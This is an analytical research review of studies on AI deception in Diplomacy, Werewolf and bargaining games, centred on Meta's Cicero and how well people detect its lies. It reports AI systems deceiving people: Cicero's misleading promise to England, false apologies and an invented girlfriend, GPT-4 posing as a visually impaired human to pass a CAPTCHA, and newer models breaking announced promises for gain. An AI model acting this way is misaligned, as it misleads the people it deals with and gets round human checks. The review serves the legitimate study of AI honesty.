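If players suspect 11% of lies ($H$) and 7% of truthful messages ($F$), the share of all messages they suspect ($S$) cannot exceed 11%, even if every message from Cicero was a lie. Players suspected 14.4%. Because the hit rate $H$ is so uncertain, a fairer test uses the top of its range, 24%. Cicero would then have had to lie in more than 40% of its messages to draw that much suspicion. With the rates from the all-human test games, it would have had to lie in about 60%.

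Cicero was built to write messages that match its plans, so it is unlikely to have lied on that scale. The gap therefore can't be explained by Cicero lying more often and players detecting its lies at the usual rate. Either players were more willing to call a message from Cicero a lie, as this view holds, or something in Cicero's messages made them look false more often than human messages did.

### What the experts' labels show

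Experts also read 1,868 messages that humans had received from Cicero and from one another. Players had suspected 289 of these, and the experts agreed about only five. At first sight, the players seem to have been wrong about 98% of the messages they suspected.

It is less damning once the experts' total is taken into account. They flagged only 12 of the 1,868 messages, so even a perfect player who suspected 289 could have agreed with them 12 times at most. The comparison also works in the other direction:

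| | Experts flagged it | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| Player suspected it | 5 | 284 |
| Player believed it | 7 | 1,572 |

Players suspected five of the 12 messages that experts flagged (42%), but only 15% of the rest. If suspicion were unrelated to the experts' flags, players would do this well about 3% of the time. Although many of their suspicions were about other things, they may have carried some information about broken promises, but 12 messages are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

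In the sample of 1,611 messages from humans, the senders had labelled 75 as lies, and the experts agreed on only three. People presumably know when they are lying, so the experts must have been looking for something else. Wongkamjan and colleagues say the experts labelled lies, but use those labels to grade a detector of broken commitments. The experts were probably checking whether players' moves matched their messages, and would not have marked a false declaration of friendship as a lie.

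Experts also flagged 13 messages that the senders had not labelled as lies, out of 16 flagged in total. Some of the 13 were presumably promises that the sender meant and later dropped, like France's promise to stay out of Burgundy. Others may have been carelessly labelled, which is likely enough when a player has ten minutes to negotiate with six opponents and mark every message. The researchers say that human lie annotation "is not always correct", but that is too harsh on players who changed their plans after labelling a message.

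These results undermine the simplest argument that players are too suspicious. The experts' test missed 72 of 75 statements that people admitted were lies, so its failure to flag 284 suspected messages does not show that the senders were honest.

### False statements that break no promise

Cicero could say something untrue without promising a move in several ways, including by sending messages that made no sense. Bakhtin and colleagues had two expert players judge unfiltered messages that Cicero generated in 126 situations. The experts rated 93% of the messages as consistent with its planned moves, but only 87% as consistent with the state of the game. Recipients can easily notice errors about the game because they can see the board. In ten league games played by an earlier version of Cicero, experts marked 214 of 1,457 messages (15%) as not sensible.

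The filters in Cicero's final version removed most nonsensical messages, catching 83% of them on one test set. Bakhtin and colleagues warn in their study's supplement that a single nonsensical message could make an ally stop trusting Cicero.

A player who received one of these messages had to label it truth or lie. Senders had a neutral option, but receivers had no way to record that a message was irrelevant, confused or impossible to interpret. Some of the 1,005 suspicions may have come from receivers who simply couldn't make sense of the message. A third option for receivers would have been an easy way to find out.

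Jonathan May, one of the researchers behind the games with Cicero, called its conversation "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing" in a University of Southern California news article, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024). Taken literally, this goes further than the study's own data. If Cicero's words had no connection with its moves, the detector should have found far more than 53 broken commitments in 6,960 messages. But May's description would fit a program that often sent vague or irrelevant messages, which would not be counted as broken commitments.

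Cicero also made false excuses. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who helped to develop Cicero, describes them in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. When Cicero planned something that a player would dislike, it generated candidate messages that were honest about the plan. A filter rejected all of them as bad for its prospects, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it would quite often apologise, claiming that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra supposes that it picked up the excuse from human games, where people often say this after a silence.

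The apology promises no move, so the detector can't count it as a broken commitment. A player who marked it as a lie would have been right, but the statistics would have recorded a suspicion of Cicero with no broken commitment behind it. Zijlstra gives no figures, and he says that players often accepted the excuse the first time. Some of the suspicions could therefore have been justified, but his account doesn't show how many.

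By his account, Cicero tended to stop writing to a player it was about to attack, whereas a human may send a reassuring lie to keep the victim calm. This silence lowers Cicero's rate of broken commitments but doesn't make it safer to rely on, because the neighbour still loses the territory. Some players may have learned to distrust Cicero from its moves on the board, and then distrusted its accurate messages too.

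Park and colleagues treat another falsehood, Cicero's story about being on the phone with its girlfriend, as a bald-faced lie that may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The players in that game didn't know they were playing a program. Among players told to expect one, such a remark might well have had the opposite effect.

The evidence supports a narrow version of this view. Players suspected Cicero far more often than it broke promises about moves, and its broken promises cannot explain the extra suspicion. It is still unclear whether that suspicion was unfair, because nobody has counted Cicero's other false statements.

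Even the narrow version of this view is about one program, Cicero, which dates from 2022 and ties its messages to a plan. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sustainability game in which language-model agents announced whether they would attack next turn, and whom. The agents acted against 44% of their announcements without permission to lie and 65% with it. Most of the mismatches were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't make it, or diversions, in which it attacked someone else. Permission had little effect on how often agents attacked after promising peace. The study counts every mismatch as a lie, though some agents may just have changed their plans. Still, a player who expected these agents to be as dependable as Cicero would have been badly misled.

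### What Cicero's plans could settle

Cicero's logged plans could stand in for the labels that it never attached. If the logs preserve the plan behind every message, researchers could sort its promises about the current turn like this:

| | Move is in the final orders | Move is missing from the final orders |
|---|---|---|
| Move was in the plan when Cicero wrote | Kept promise | Promise dropped later |
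| Move was not in the plan when Cicero wrote | False when sent, true in the end | False when sent, and broken |

The detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built can separate the two columns but not the two rows.

People who have studied Cicero disagree about the bottom row, the promises that were false when sent. In a Reddit Q&A that Meta's researchers held as MetaAI_Official, a team member named Goff said that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. If he is right, nearly all of its broken commitments belong in the top row. Park and colleagues describe one case as premeditated deception, in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep. That case would belong in the bottom row. Their evidence is the messages and the moves, which look the same whether Cicero intended to break its commitment from the start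 or changed its plan later.

Meta's own tests suggest that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. In five games with an early version, annotators found 20 such messages out of 1,013. A filter for these contradictions caught 13 of the 20, but also discarded 24% of the other messages. At those rates, slightly under 1% of the messages Cicero sent would still have contradicted its plan. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because the team tuned the filter on the same 20 messages.

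If the rate was similar in the later games, humans received 60 or 70 such messages from Cicero. That is more than the 45 lies they received from each other, and enough for a first estimate of how often people catch an AI's false promises. Researchers could also check whether players doubted those messages more often than messages that matched the plan. If so, at least part of their suspicion reflected Cicero's actual conduct.

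Wongkamjan and colleagues already recorded 2,632 sets of Cicero's planned moves and used them to measure persuasion. They treated these as its intentions before a conversation could change them. Sorting the promises would require Cicero's plan at the time of each message, because the plan kept changing.

To test Cicero's excuse that it saw a message too late, a researcher could check when it received the message and whether it had used it in planning. Claims about the board are easy to check against the actual position. Promises about later turns are harder to check because Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates human players supplied the moves after that.

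Offers of lasting alliance are the hardest to classify as lies or honest statements. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero's planning related dialogue only to the current turn's moves and did not model how it might affect a relationship over the game. Cicero therefore had no long-term plan that an offer of alliance could match or contradict. A player who marked such an offer as a lie was wrong if lying requires a contrary intention, but had a fair point if offering an alliance implies an intention to keep it.

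## The view that AI can deceive people unnoticed

The players who marked so many of Cicero's messages as lies knew that a program was taking part. Cicero's earlier opponents, in 2022, did not know, and hardly any of them seem to have guessed. People who think that AI can deceive unnoticed often start from those games. They claim both that people don't realise they are dealing with a machine and that people don't realise it is misleading them, but the evidence for the first claim is much better.

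### Cicero's anonymous league

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in a league on the website webDiplomacy, where it played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and could not see one another's usernames. The site told its users that it had taken part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these games included a program until the research was over.

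Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points per game, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game messages suggesting that a player thought Cicero was a machine. After one game, a player wondered in the chat whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the rest of the league did not identify it as one.

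This is good evidence that Cicero could pass as a person when nobody was looking for a program. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had asked every player which opponents were human, because a player may have doubts and not mention them. Players in the later games knew to look for a program, and they became fairly good at identifying Cicero.

The league provides much less evidence about lies. Players did not label messages, so nobody knows which of Cicero's statements they doubted. A player could easily think that Cicero was human and still suspect it of lying, since Diplomacy players expect each other to lie. Cicero's high score doesn't show whether players believed it either, because it could win by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues credit its success mainly to strategy, not communication.

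### A promise to defend England

Meta's team said they had designed Cicero to be largely honest. They trained it on a "truthful" subset of human messages, and team member Mike Lewis said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park and colleagues read transcripts of its games and concluded that it was "an expert liar".

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, off England's coast. It then promised to protect England against any such invasion. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the two of them could now attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have made the promise to England sincerely and changed its mind afterwards, because it had already planned the attack.

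The order of the messages rules out a simple change of plan. But Cicero recomputed its plan with every message, so its plan may have changed between writing to Germany and writing to England. It may have briefly switched to helping England and then back. It may also have had no relevant plan, because the promise was about what France would do if someone invaded, and Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current turn. Or the plan may still have been to attack, in which case the message contradicted it and the filter for such contradictions failed. Only this last possibility resembles an ordinary lie, in which the speaker says one thing while planning another.

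England was misled in every case. Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't require Cicero to have planned against its promise, so they can count the promise as deceptive if it was part of a regular pattern that helped Cicero win. Whether Cicero also planned to break the promise when making it depends on its logged plans.

### The broken agreement with Russia

In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked the human playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

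A change of plan would explain this attack well. Cicero predicted what other players would do, and if it predicted an attack from Russia, attacking first may have looked like the best move. In that case, its explanation may have been accurate. But people often justify betrayals this way, and Cicero's language model learned from their messages, so the explanation could also be an imitation of theirs. If Meta kept Cicero's predictions for Russia, they would show whether it expected to be attacked.

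The agreement itself raises the same difficulty as Cicero's offers of lasting alliance, because there was no long-term plan behind it, honest or otherwise.

Russia certainly noticed the betrayal, though only after the attack. The player told Cicero that it was now "obviously a threat to everyone".

### The invented girlfriend

After its servers broke down for ten minutes, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That was false whatever its plans were. Cicero was probably imitating the people whose games it had learned to write from, since people give similar excuses when they leave a game for ten minutes.

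Whether the remark was a lie depends on whether a lie requires the speaker to know the truth. Park and colleagues' definition requires a systematic pattern, which one remark cannot show. Zijlstra described Cicero repeatedly claiming that it had seen a message too late, which comes closer to such a pattern.

This case is the most relevant of the three to whether people notice a machine, because a player who believed Cicero had a girlfriend had to believe it was human. Park and colleagues also describe a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. Imitation explains this false claim less well, because the claim got GPT-4 past the obstacle in its task.

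### Whether a good record answers the charge

Cicero's defenders can reply that it broke fewer commitments than humans did in the later games. Park and colleagues selected examples of deception but did not report how often it happened, so they haven't shown that Cicero was less honest than the people it played.

A player that keeps nearly every promise can still do harm by breaking one when it matters most. In the game with the promise to England, Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say that its deception helped it win. That is plausible, but a program that planned as well as Cicero might have won without deceiving anyone.

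Both sides could therefore be right about Cicero, because it may have been more reliable than most players and still have misled some of them badly. Neither side knows how many of Cicero's false statements people believed.

### Questioning two language models

Cicero's language model had only 2.7 billion parameters and wrote messages to fit moves that a separate planner had chosen. Newer language models can invent a false story and defend it under questioning. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell when a model was doing this.

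Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective questioning two AI suspects, both running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In one story, somebody had sent an insulting email from the festival's account. The guilty suspect had instructions to seem open, to mislead when necessary, and to lie if that helped it survive. The innocent one had instructions to always tell the truth. Visitors knew that exactly one suspect was deceptive. They could ask each suspect up to four questions and then had to shut one down.

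They chose correctly in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%. Guessing would give 50%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so the visitors probably did have some ability, but not much. For a judge who has to pick the liar from a pair, the measure of ability used earlier is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(p) = 1.41 \times z(0.566) \approx 0.24,$$

where $p$ is the proportion of correct choices. Bond and DePaulo's laboratory averages gave almost the same result, 0.23, for people judging other people. Visitors therefore seem to have been about as bad at catching GPT-4.1 as people are at catching strangers on video. The tasks differ a great deal, and RogueAI had no human suspects, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, it gives no reason to think that the model was an unusually good liar.

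Asking more questions didn't help. Visitors who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Visitors who directly accused a suspect were right in 50.6% of sessions, compared with 60.2% for those who did not. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already made up their minds, and that the accusation gave the suspect a chance to deny it convincingly. Visitors who had no idea may also have been more likely to accuse a suspect.

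A simple statistical program did better than the visitors, picking out the deceptive suspect 75.6% of the time using only the length of the answers and the number of hedging words, question marks and ellipses. Candussio and colleagues conclude that people overlooked reliable signs of deception. But the program had learned from sessions with known answers, whereas visitors had no training. The most useful sign was that the deceptive suspect asked more questions back. It may have done this because it was instructed to divert certain questions, not because language models generally do it when they lie.

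RogueAI made detection easier than Diplomacy does in one way, because the festival's visitors knew that one of the two suspects was deceptive. But it also made detection harder, because visitors had only the suspects' own words about an invented crime. Diplomacy players can look at the map, ask a neighbour, or compare last turn's promises with the orders. The visitors' poor results show how little people can learn from an AI's answers alone, but players in a negotiation game usually have more evidence.

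### Liars in hidden-role games

To find out whether AI lies better than people, researchers need to compare the two in the same game. Kao, Vats and Davis did this with Mafia, also known as Werewolf, in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026). In this game, a few players are secretly killers and pretend to be innocent, while the others discuss who the killers might be and vote to remove suspects.

Kao and colleagues ran 35 games with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafia members. They compared these with 28 games that other researchers had recorded among people recruited online. In both sets, the mafia role involved lying. Another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, then read each transcript without being told the roles and named two suspects.

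| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Judge named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guessing would name at least one | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Judge named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing would name both | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The judge did worse on the AI games, but this is weak evidence for Kao and colleagues' inference that language models deceive better than humans. The judge read each game several times, stopping at the end of the first day, then the second day, and so on, and the percentages pool all these readings. Even if every reading had come from a separate game, chance alone would produce a six-point gap more than a third of the time. Random guessing would also produce part of the gap, because the human games had slightly fewer players on average. Among the few games that reached a fourth day, the judge did better on the AI transcripts.

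The transcripts also differed greatly in length, with GPT-4o games averaging about 29,500 words and human games about 430. The judge may have struggled with the longer transcripts, though it became more accurate as it read further into a game. Above all, no person judged either set, so the study can't show whether the AI killers would have fooled people.

In *CaM-Wolf*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with four AI agents, which appeared as talking avatars. The researchers' own agent, also called CaM-Wolf, received an average of 0.05 votes per game from the human player, or about one vote every twenty games. An agent that used ReAct, a simpler way of prompting a model, received 0.88 votes per game. CaM-Wolf won 46.8% of its games, about the same as the humans' 45.2%.

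Zhang and colleagues say that CaM-Wolf convinced people that it was trustworthy. However, they do not separate the games in which it was a werewolf from those in which it was an innocent villager, and a villager who gets no votes hasn't deceived anybody. CaM-Wolf may also have needed only to look less suspicious than ReAct, because a player who votes against the most suspicious agent leaves the others alone. Its training rewarded it for working out other players' roles from good evidence, not for lying, so it may have done well partly by arguing sensibly.

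The most direct comparison of human and AI liars is evidence against this view. *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, used Avalon, a game in which a secret Evil team tries to defeat the other players while appearing to be on their side. Evil teams that included AI agents did much worse than all-human Evil teams, and those that mixed a human with an AI agent did especially badly.

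The mixed teams' trouble counts against the idea that a language model is automatically a better deceiver than a person, but it doesn't show that the other players saw through the AI's lies. An Evil team can also lose because its members vote badly or fail to work together, which might be what happened here.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese Werewolf games, examines the messages more directly. Twelve language models played 150 games in which some had the role of a wolf. Five other models saw a few labelled examples, then tried to tell wolves from villagers from a single statement. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three people also rated the style of 392 statements and gave wolves higher scores for traits including emotion and excessive self-defence. The raters didn't guess who was a wolf, so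 it is unclear whether they would have used these differences to identify wolves. Cui and colleagues also didn't check which statements were false, and a wolf can say many true things.

### How often newer models break promises

An AI has more chances to deceive people if it often breaks its promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), measured how often four models from 2025 broke theirs in full games of Diplomacy among language models. Each of the four played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o found the promises in France's messages, and another decided whether France's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The other two models were in between.

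The models broke between 10% and 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept the promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that limited their freedom.

Incompetence could explain some of this. To stay neutral, a model only has to avoid attacking, but to support an ally, it must write an order that matches the ally's move exactly. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the researchers had noticed early on that the models had trouble with support orders. The judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help but got the order wrong could look the same as one that had lied.

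These rates are per promise, so they can't be compared with Cicero's, which Wongkamjan and colleagues counted per message. *Cooperate to Compete* is a better comparison, and it found that people failed to follow through on about a third of their deals. Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate is similar, though the games and the scoring differ.

In a second experiment, Duffy and colleagues instructed models to lie. A model played Turkey in a position where every other power regarded it as an enemy, and it had to win them over. Lies succeeded about 11% of the time, and appeals to reason, fairness or empathy hardly ever worked. But the players who believed the lies were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small.

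*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), removes the difficulty of writing orders. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played simple games in which every player announces an action and then chooses one in private. The researchers worked out what a player could gain by breaking its announcement:

$$\Gamma_i = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^{\text{pub}}) - u_i(a^{\text{pub}})$$

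Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a^{\text{pub}}$ is the set of actions that everyone announced, and $a_{-i}^{\text{pub}}$ is what the others announced. In one game, for example, three players decide whether to volunteer for an unpleasant job. A volunteer gets nothing, and a player who stays out gets $1 if somebody else volunteers. If all three announce that they will volunteer, any one of them can gain $1 by staying out while the others keep their word, so $\Gamma_i = 1$.

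On average, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of situations, with rates from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The average matches the success rate in RogueAI only by coincidence. Models took 72.9% of their chances to gain without harming the group, as in the volunteering example, and 38.4% of their chances to gain at the group's expense.

The researchers didn't tell the models to lie, but they did instruct them to make a strategic decision that maximised their own outcome. They also chose the models' announcements. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but a model that chose its own announcement might announce what it actually meant to do. When they broke a promise, most models rarely acknowledged the promise in their written reasoning. Such a model resembles Cicero agreeing to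 peace with Russia, because it can be unreliable without any sign that it set out to deceive.

### What a Diplomacy test would need

The studies of newer models differ in who could lie, why they lied, and who tried to catch them.

| Study | Who could lie | Reason to lie | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candussio and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Permission to lie and instructions to mislead | Festival visitors |
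| Kao and colleagues | GPT-4o; humans in separate games | Secret role | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI agents and one human | Secret role | Human and AI players, by voting |
| *Secret Robot* | AI agents and humans | Secret role | Other players |
| Cui and colleagues | Twelve language models | Secret role | Five language models; three people rated style only |
| Duffy and colleagues, promises | Four language models | Winning the game | GPT-4o, for broken promises only |
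| Duffy and colleagues, persuasion | Three language models | Instructions to lie | Mistral-Small |
| Shi and colleagues | Nine language models | A higher payoff | Nobody; a program compared words with actions |

In a direct test, people would play Diplomacy with current language models and mark the messages they suspect are lies. Duffy and colleagues' games used models that were current at the time, but no people played. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, by Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), gave language models situations from human games and compared their negotiating tactics with those of the human players. The tactics differed, but training on human messages made the models' tactics more like the players'. Such training might make a model harder to recognise as a machine, but the study did not measure whether people would believe what the models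 wrote.

As with Cicero, the researchers would need to know the plan behind each message to tell whether players had detected a lie or doubted a true statement. They would also need to compare the AI with human liars in the same games. People miss most human lies, so fooling them just as often would not show that an AI is better at deception than people are.

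## Whether knowing that a partner is an AI creates the suspicion

Players who knew that a program was in the game suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as messages from other people. They may have doubted Cicero's messages because some were vague or wrong about the board, in which case they would have doubted the same messages from a person. Or people may trust machines less, and would have believed the same messages if they had thought a person wrote them. Newer programs that write better will arouse less suspicion if the writing was the problem, but if distrust of machines was the problem, better writing will help only when people mistake the program for a person.

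### Why the games with Cicero cannot separate the explanations

In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, Cicero wrote all the machine's messages and people wrote the rest, so wording and identity always changed together. The study had no comparison group of players who didn't know about the program. Players in the anonymous 2022 league didn't know about it, but they did not label messages.

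The messages also influenced the players' guesses about which opponents were Cicero. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, congratulates Italy on a capture that never happened. Italy might mark the message as a lie because it is false, and then conclude that Austria is a program. Or Italy might already think Austria is a program, and mark the message as a lie for that reason. Either way, the researchers would see a suspected lie and a guess of "AI".

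The researchers collected players' guesses about whether each opponent was Cicero. They could still use these guesses to count how often players suspected Cicero when they thought it was a person, and how often players suspected people they thought were Cicero. The paper reports neither figure. Even these counts would not settle whether knowing that a partner is an AI creates the suspicion, because a player who thinks Cicero is a person has probably received its more convincing messages.

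The survey has the same weakness. In 45% of the 42 responses, players agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and in 17% they agreed that AI players had. But players were rating the opponents they believed to be AIs, and they may have decided who was an AI partly from how openly each opponent talked.

### How well players identified Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can "reliably (but not perfectly)" identify Cicero. They scored the guesses with an F-score, calculated the same way as lie F1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and returning players did better.

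Whether 0.81 is a good score depends on whether it measures success at finding AIs or at finding humans, which the paper does not specify. About two-thirds of a person's opponents were copies of Cicero. A player who called everybody an AI would therefore have a hit rate of 1 and a precision of about two-thirds for finding AIs, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8.$$

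The figure is between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how many games had two, three or four people and how the researchers averaged the scores.

| Guesses | F-score for finding AIs | F-score for finding humans |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is an AI | about 0.80 | 0 |
| Everyone is human | 0 | about 0.50 |
| A coin toss for each opponent | about 0.57 | about 0.40 |
| Players after the first turn | 0.58, if this is the score reported | 0.58, if this is the score reported |
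| Players at the end | 0.81, if this is the score reported | 0.81, if this is the score reported |

The players did very well if the score is for identifying humans. If it is for identifying AIs, which seems more natural in a study of Cicero, they began with the score they would have got by tossing a coin and finished with the score they would have got by calling every opponent an AI. The score may have risen during the game because they learned to recognise Cicero, or because they learned how many opponents were Cicero and guessed "AI" more often.

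A score of 0.81 for finding AIs could still reflect real skill. A player facing four copies of Cicero and two people could get this score by finding 81% of the copies and being right about 81% of the opponents they call AIs. That player would correctly recognise 62% of the humans, while someone who calls everyone an AI would recognise none. The share of humans whom players wrongly called AIs would show which case is closer to the truth.

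Players seem to have been able to tell Cicero from humans to some extent, because they lied to it more often. They labelled 273 of their 5,151 messages to Cicero as lies (5.3%), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues think players lied to Cicero more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge, which would require some idea of which opponent was Cicero. But players might also have lied more to an opponent who was winning or who kept asking for their plans, whether or not they thought it was an AI. Only 29% of players agreed that they could identify all the AIs, and 33% disagreed.

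How easily people recognise an AI also depends on how it writes. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a communication game with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5. Of those with a human partner, 84% thought their partner was human, compared with only 12% of those paired with the ordinary version of GPT-5. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to write short descriptions and use analogies, the figure rose to 59%. Players who spotted Cicero in 2024 might therefore fail to spot a newer program with suitable instructions.

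People can also mistake a human for an AI. The literature review in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that most people can't reliably tell AI-written text from human text, and that they often rely on poor clues such as wordiness and grammatical errors. It also describes the "Replicant Effect", a fall in trust when someone suspects that AI had a part in a message. If the effect holds in Diplomacy, a person who writes long, careful messages could lose other players' trust by sounding like an AI.

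### People labelled as AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that a partner is an AI by keeping the partner human and changing only the label. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) did this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, with 2,234 people in the United States who bargained online in groups of three. Each player saw the two opponents labeled "Human" or "AI", but the researchers had assigned the labels and people made every decision. Players could not see their own label, so those labeled "AI" had no reason to start out playing differently.

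Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels. In each round, players had 12 points to divide and proposed divisions by choosing cells on a grid. A deal became final when at least two players held the same cell for ten seconds, and any player left out earned nothing. The points lost value steadily over two minutes. At the end, the researchers paid each player a bonus based on one randomly chosen round.

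The table gives the results from groups that contained both labels. The opening offers are from players who faced one opponent of each kind.

| Outcome | Opponent or player shown as human | Opponent or player shown as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Opening offer from a player shown as human | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
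| Opening offer from a player shown as AI | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

Players shown as AI earned about 18% less, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the gap at £0.150 per round (95% confidence interval £0.112 to £0.188). Worse terms accounted for 71% of the gap and exclusion from deals for the other 29%. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those shown as AI got less. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, even as players saw more of how their "AI" partners behaved.

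The deception seems to have worked, because only 9.2% of the players who answered a question about it said they had doubted the AIs were real. The researchers also excluded people who couldn't recall their opponents' labels. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how a label affects people who notice it, but the result may overstate the effect on people who pay less attention.

Godazgar and colleagues have shown that being taken for an AI can leave a player worse off, even when players communicate only by making and accepting proposals. Because of that limit on communication, they haven't shown that it makes people suspect lies. Someone might offer an AI less without doubting anything it says, because they expect it to accept less or because they feel less guilty about giving it a bad deal.

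### Mixed company

The label may matter most when people can compare a human with an AI. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, opponents labelled as AI received opening offers about 0.80 points lower when the other opponent was labelled as human. When both opponents had the same label, offers were about 0.49 points lower per opponent if they were labelled as AI than if they were labelled as human.

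*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that found a similar pattern for trust. Participants read profiles of Airbnb hosts and trusted them about as much when all were labelled AI as when all were labelled human. When the researchers mixed the labels, participants trusted the AI-labelled profiles significantly less.

Every game with Cicero mixed humans and AI, the setting in which labelling players as AI seems to do the most harm. But Cicero usually held most of the seats, and Godazgar and colleagues found that the earnings gap was smaller when AI-labelled players were the majority (£0.117 per round) than when they were the minority (£0.223).

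Labeling a partner as an AI doesn't always make a difference. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut placed one bot in each group of four and told the three people either that it was human or that it was an AI. Everyone then decided how much to contribute to a common fund. The group's contributions predicted people's cooperation, but the label did not. Players received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Diplomacy players see who gave each order, so they can easily hold an AI's conduct against it.

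### Lower offers without lower trust

Other bargaining experiments suggest that people can be less generous to an AI without trusting it less. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points. The first player proposed a division. If the second player refused it, they made a counter-offer, after which the first player could make one last offer. Each delay reduced the value of the points, more sharply for the second player. Some participants bargained with each other, and others bargained with the language model GPT-5.4, knowing it was an AI.

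People offered a human 41.7 points on average and the AI 38.2. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to humans but only 9 of 130 to the AI. However, they accepted offers of less than half about equally often from a human (85.3%) and from the AI (86.0%). They also reported less anger and disappointment after bargaining with the AI than with a human.

Before playing, these participants overestimated how much the AI would offer them, so an expectation of meanness doesn't seem to explain their lower offers. A simpler explanation is that they knew nobody would be paid for the AI's points. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* supports this explanation, since people in that experiment mostly stopped caring about fairness to a machine when no human received its earnings.

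Fu and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a third condition, in which the AI's earnings might determine another participant's pay. Acceptance of low offers rose to 97.6%, presumably because a refusal could now hurt a person, but people still offered the AI only 38.3 points. Godazgar and colleagues got a similar result when they told half their groups that the AI players were acting on behalf of people. The gap in earnings was £0.148 per round in those groups and £0.160 in the others, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest effect. So worthless points can't be the whole reason for low offers.

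The results also vary between games. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike in a game with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Bargaining experiments therefore don't show a consistent penalty for AI partners that could be applied to Diplomacy, and none of these experiments measured whether people thought an AI was lying.

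### What people expect an AI to do

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) found that 72 students expected AI opponents to be rational and cooperative. If the word "AI" itself suggested dishonesty, people should expect treachery from AI opponents even before exchanging messages with them. In the study's game, three players each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. Someone who expects the others to choose 50 should choose a lower number, and lower still if the others reason the same way. If everyone follows this reasoning to the end, they all choose zero.

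The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who chose zero was 4.2% against other students and 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everybody would share the prize. The students overestimated the models, which had both chosen 50 and could be beaten by any lower number.

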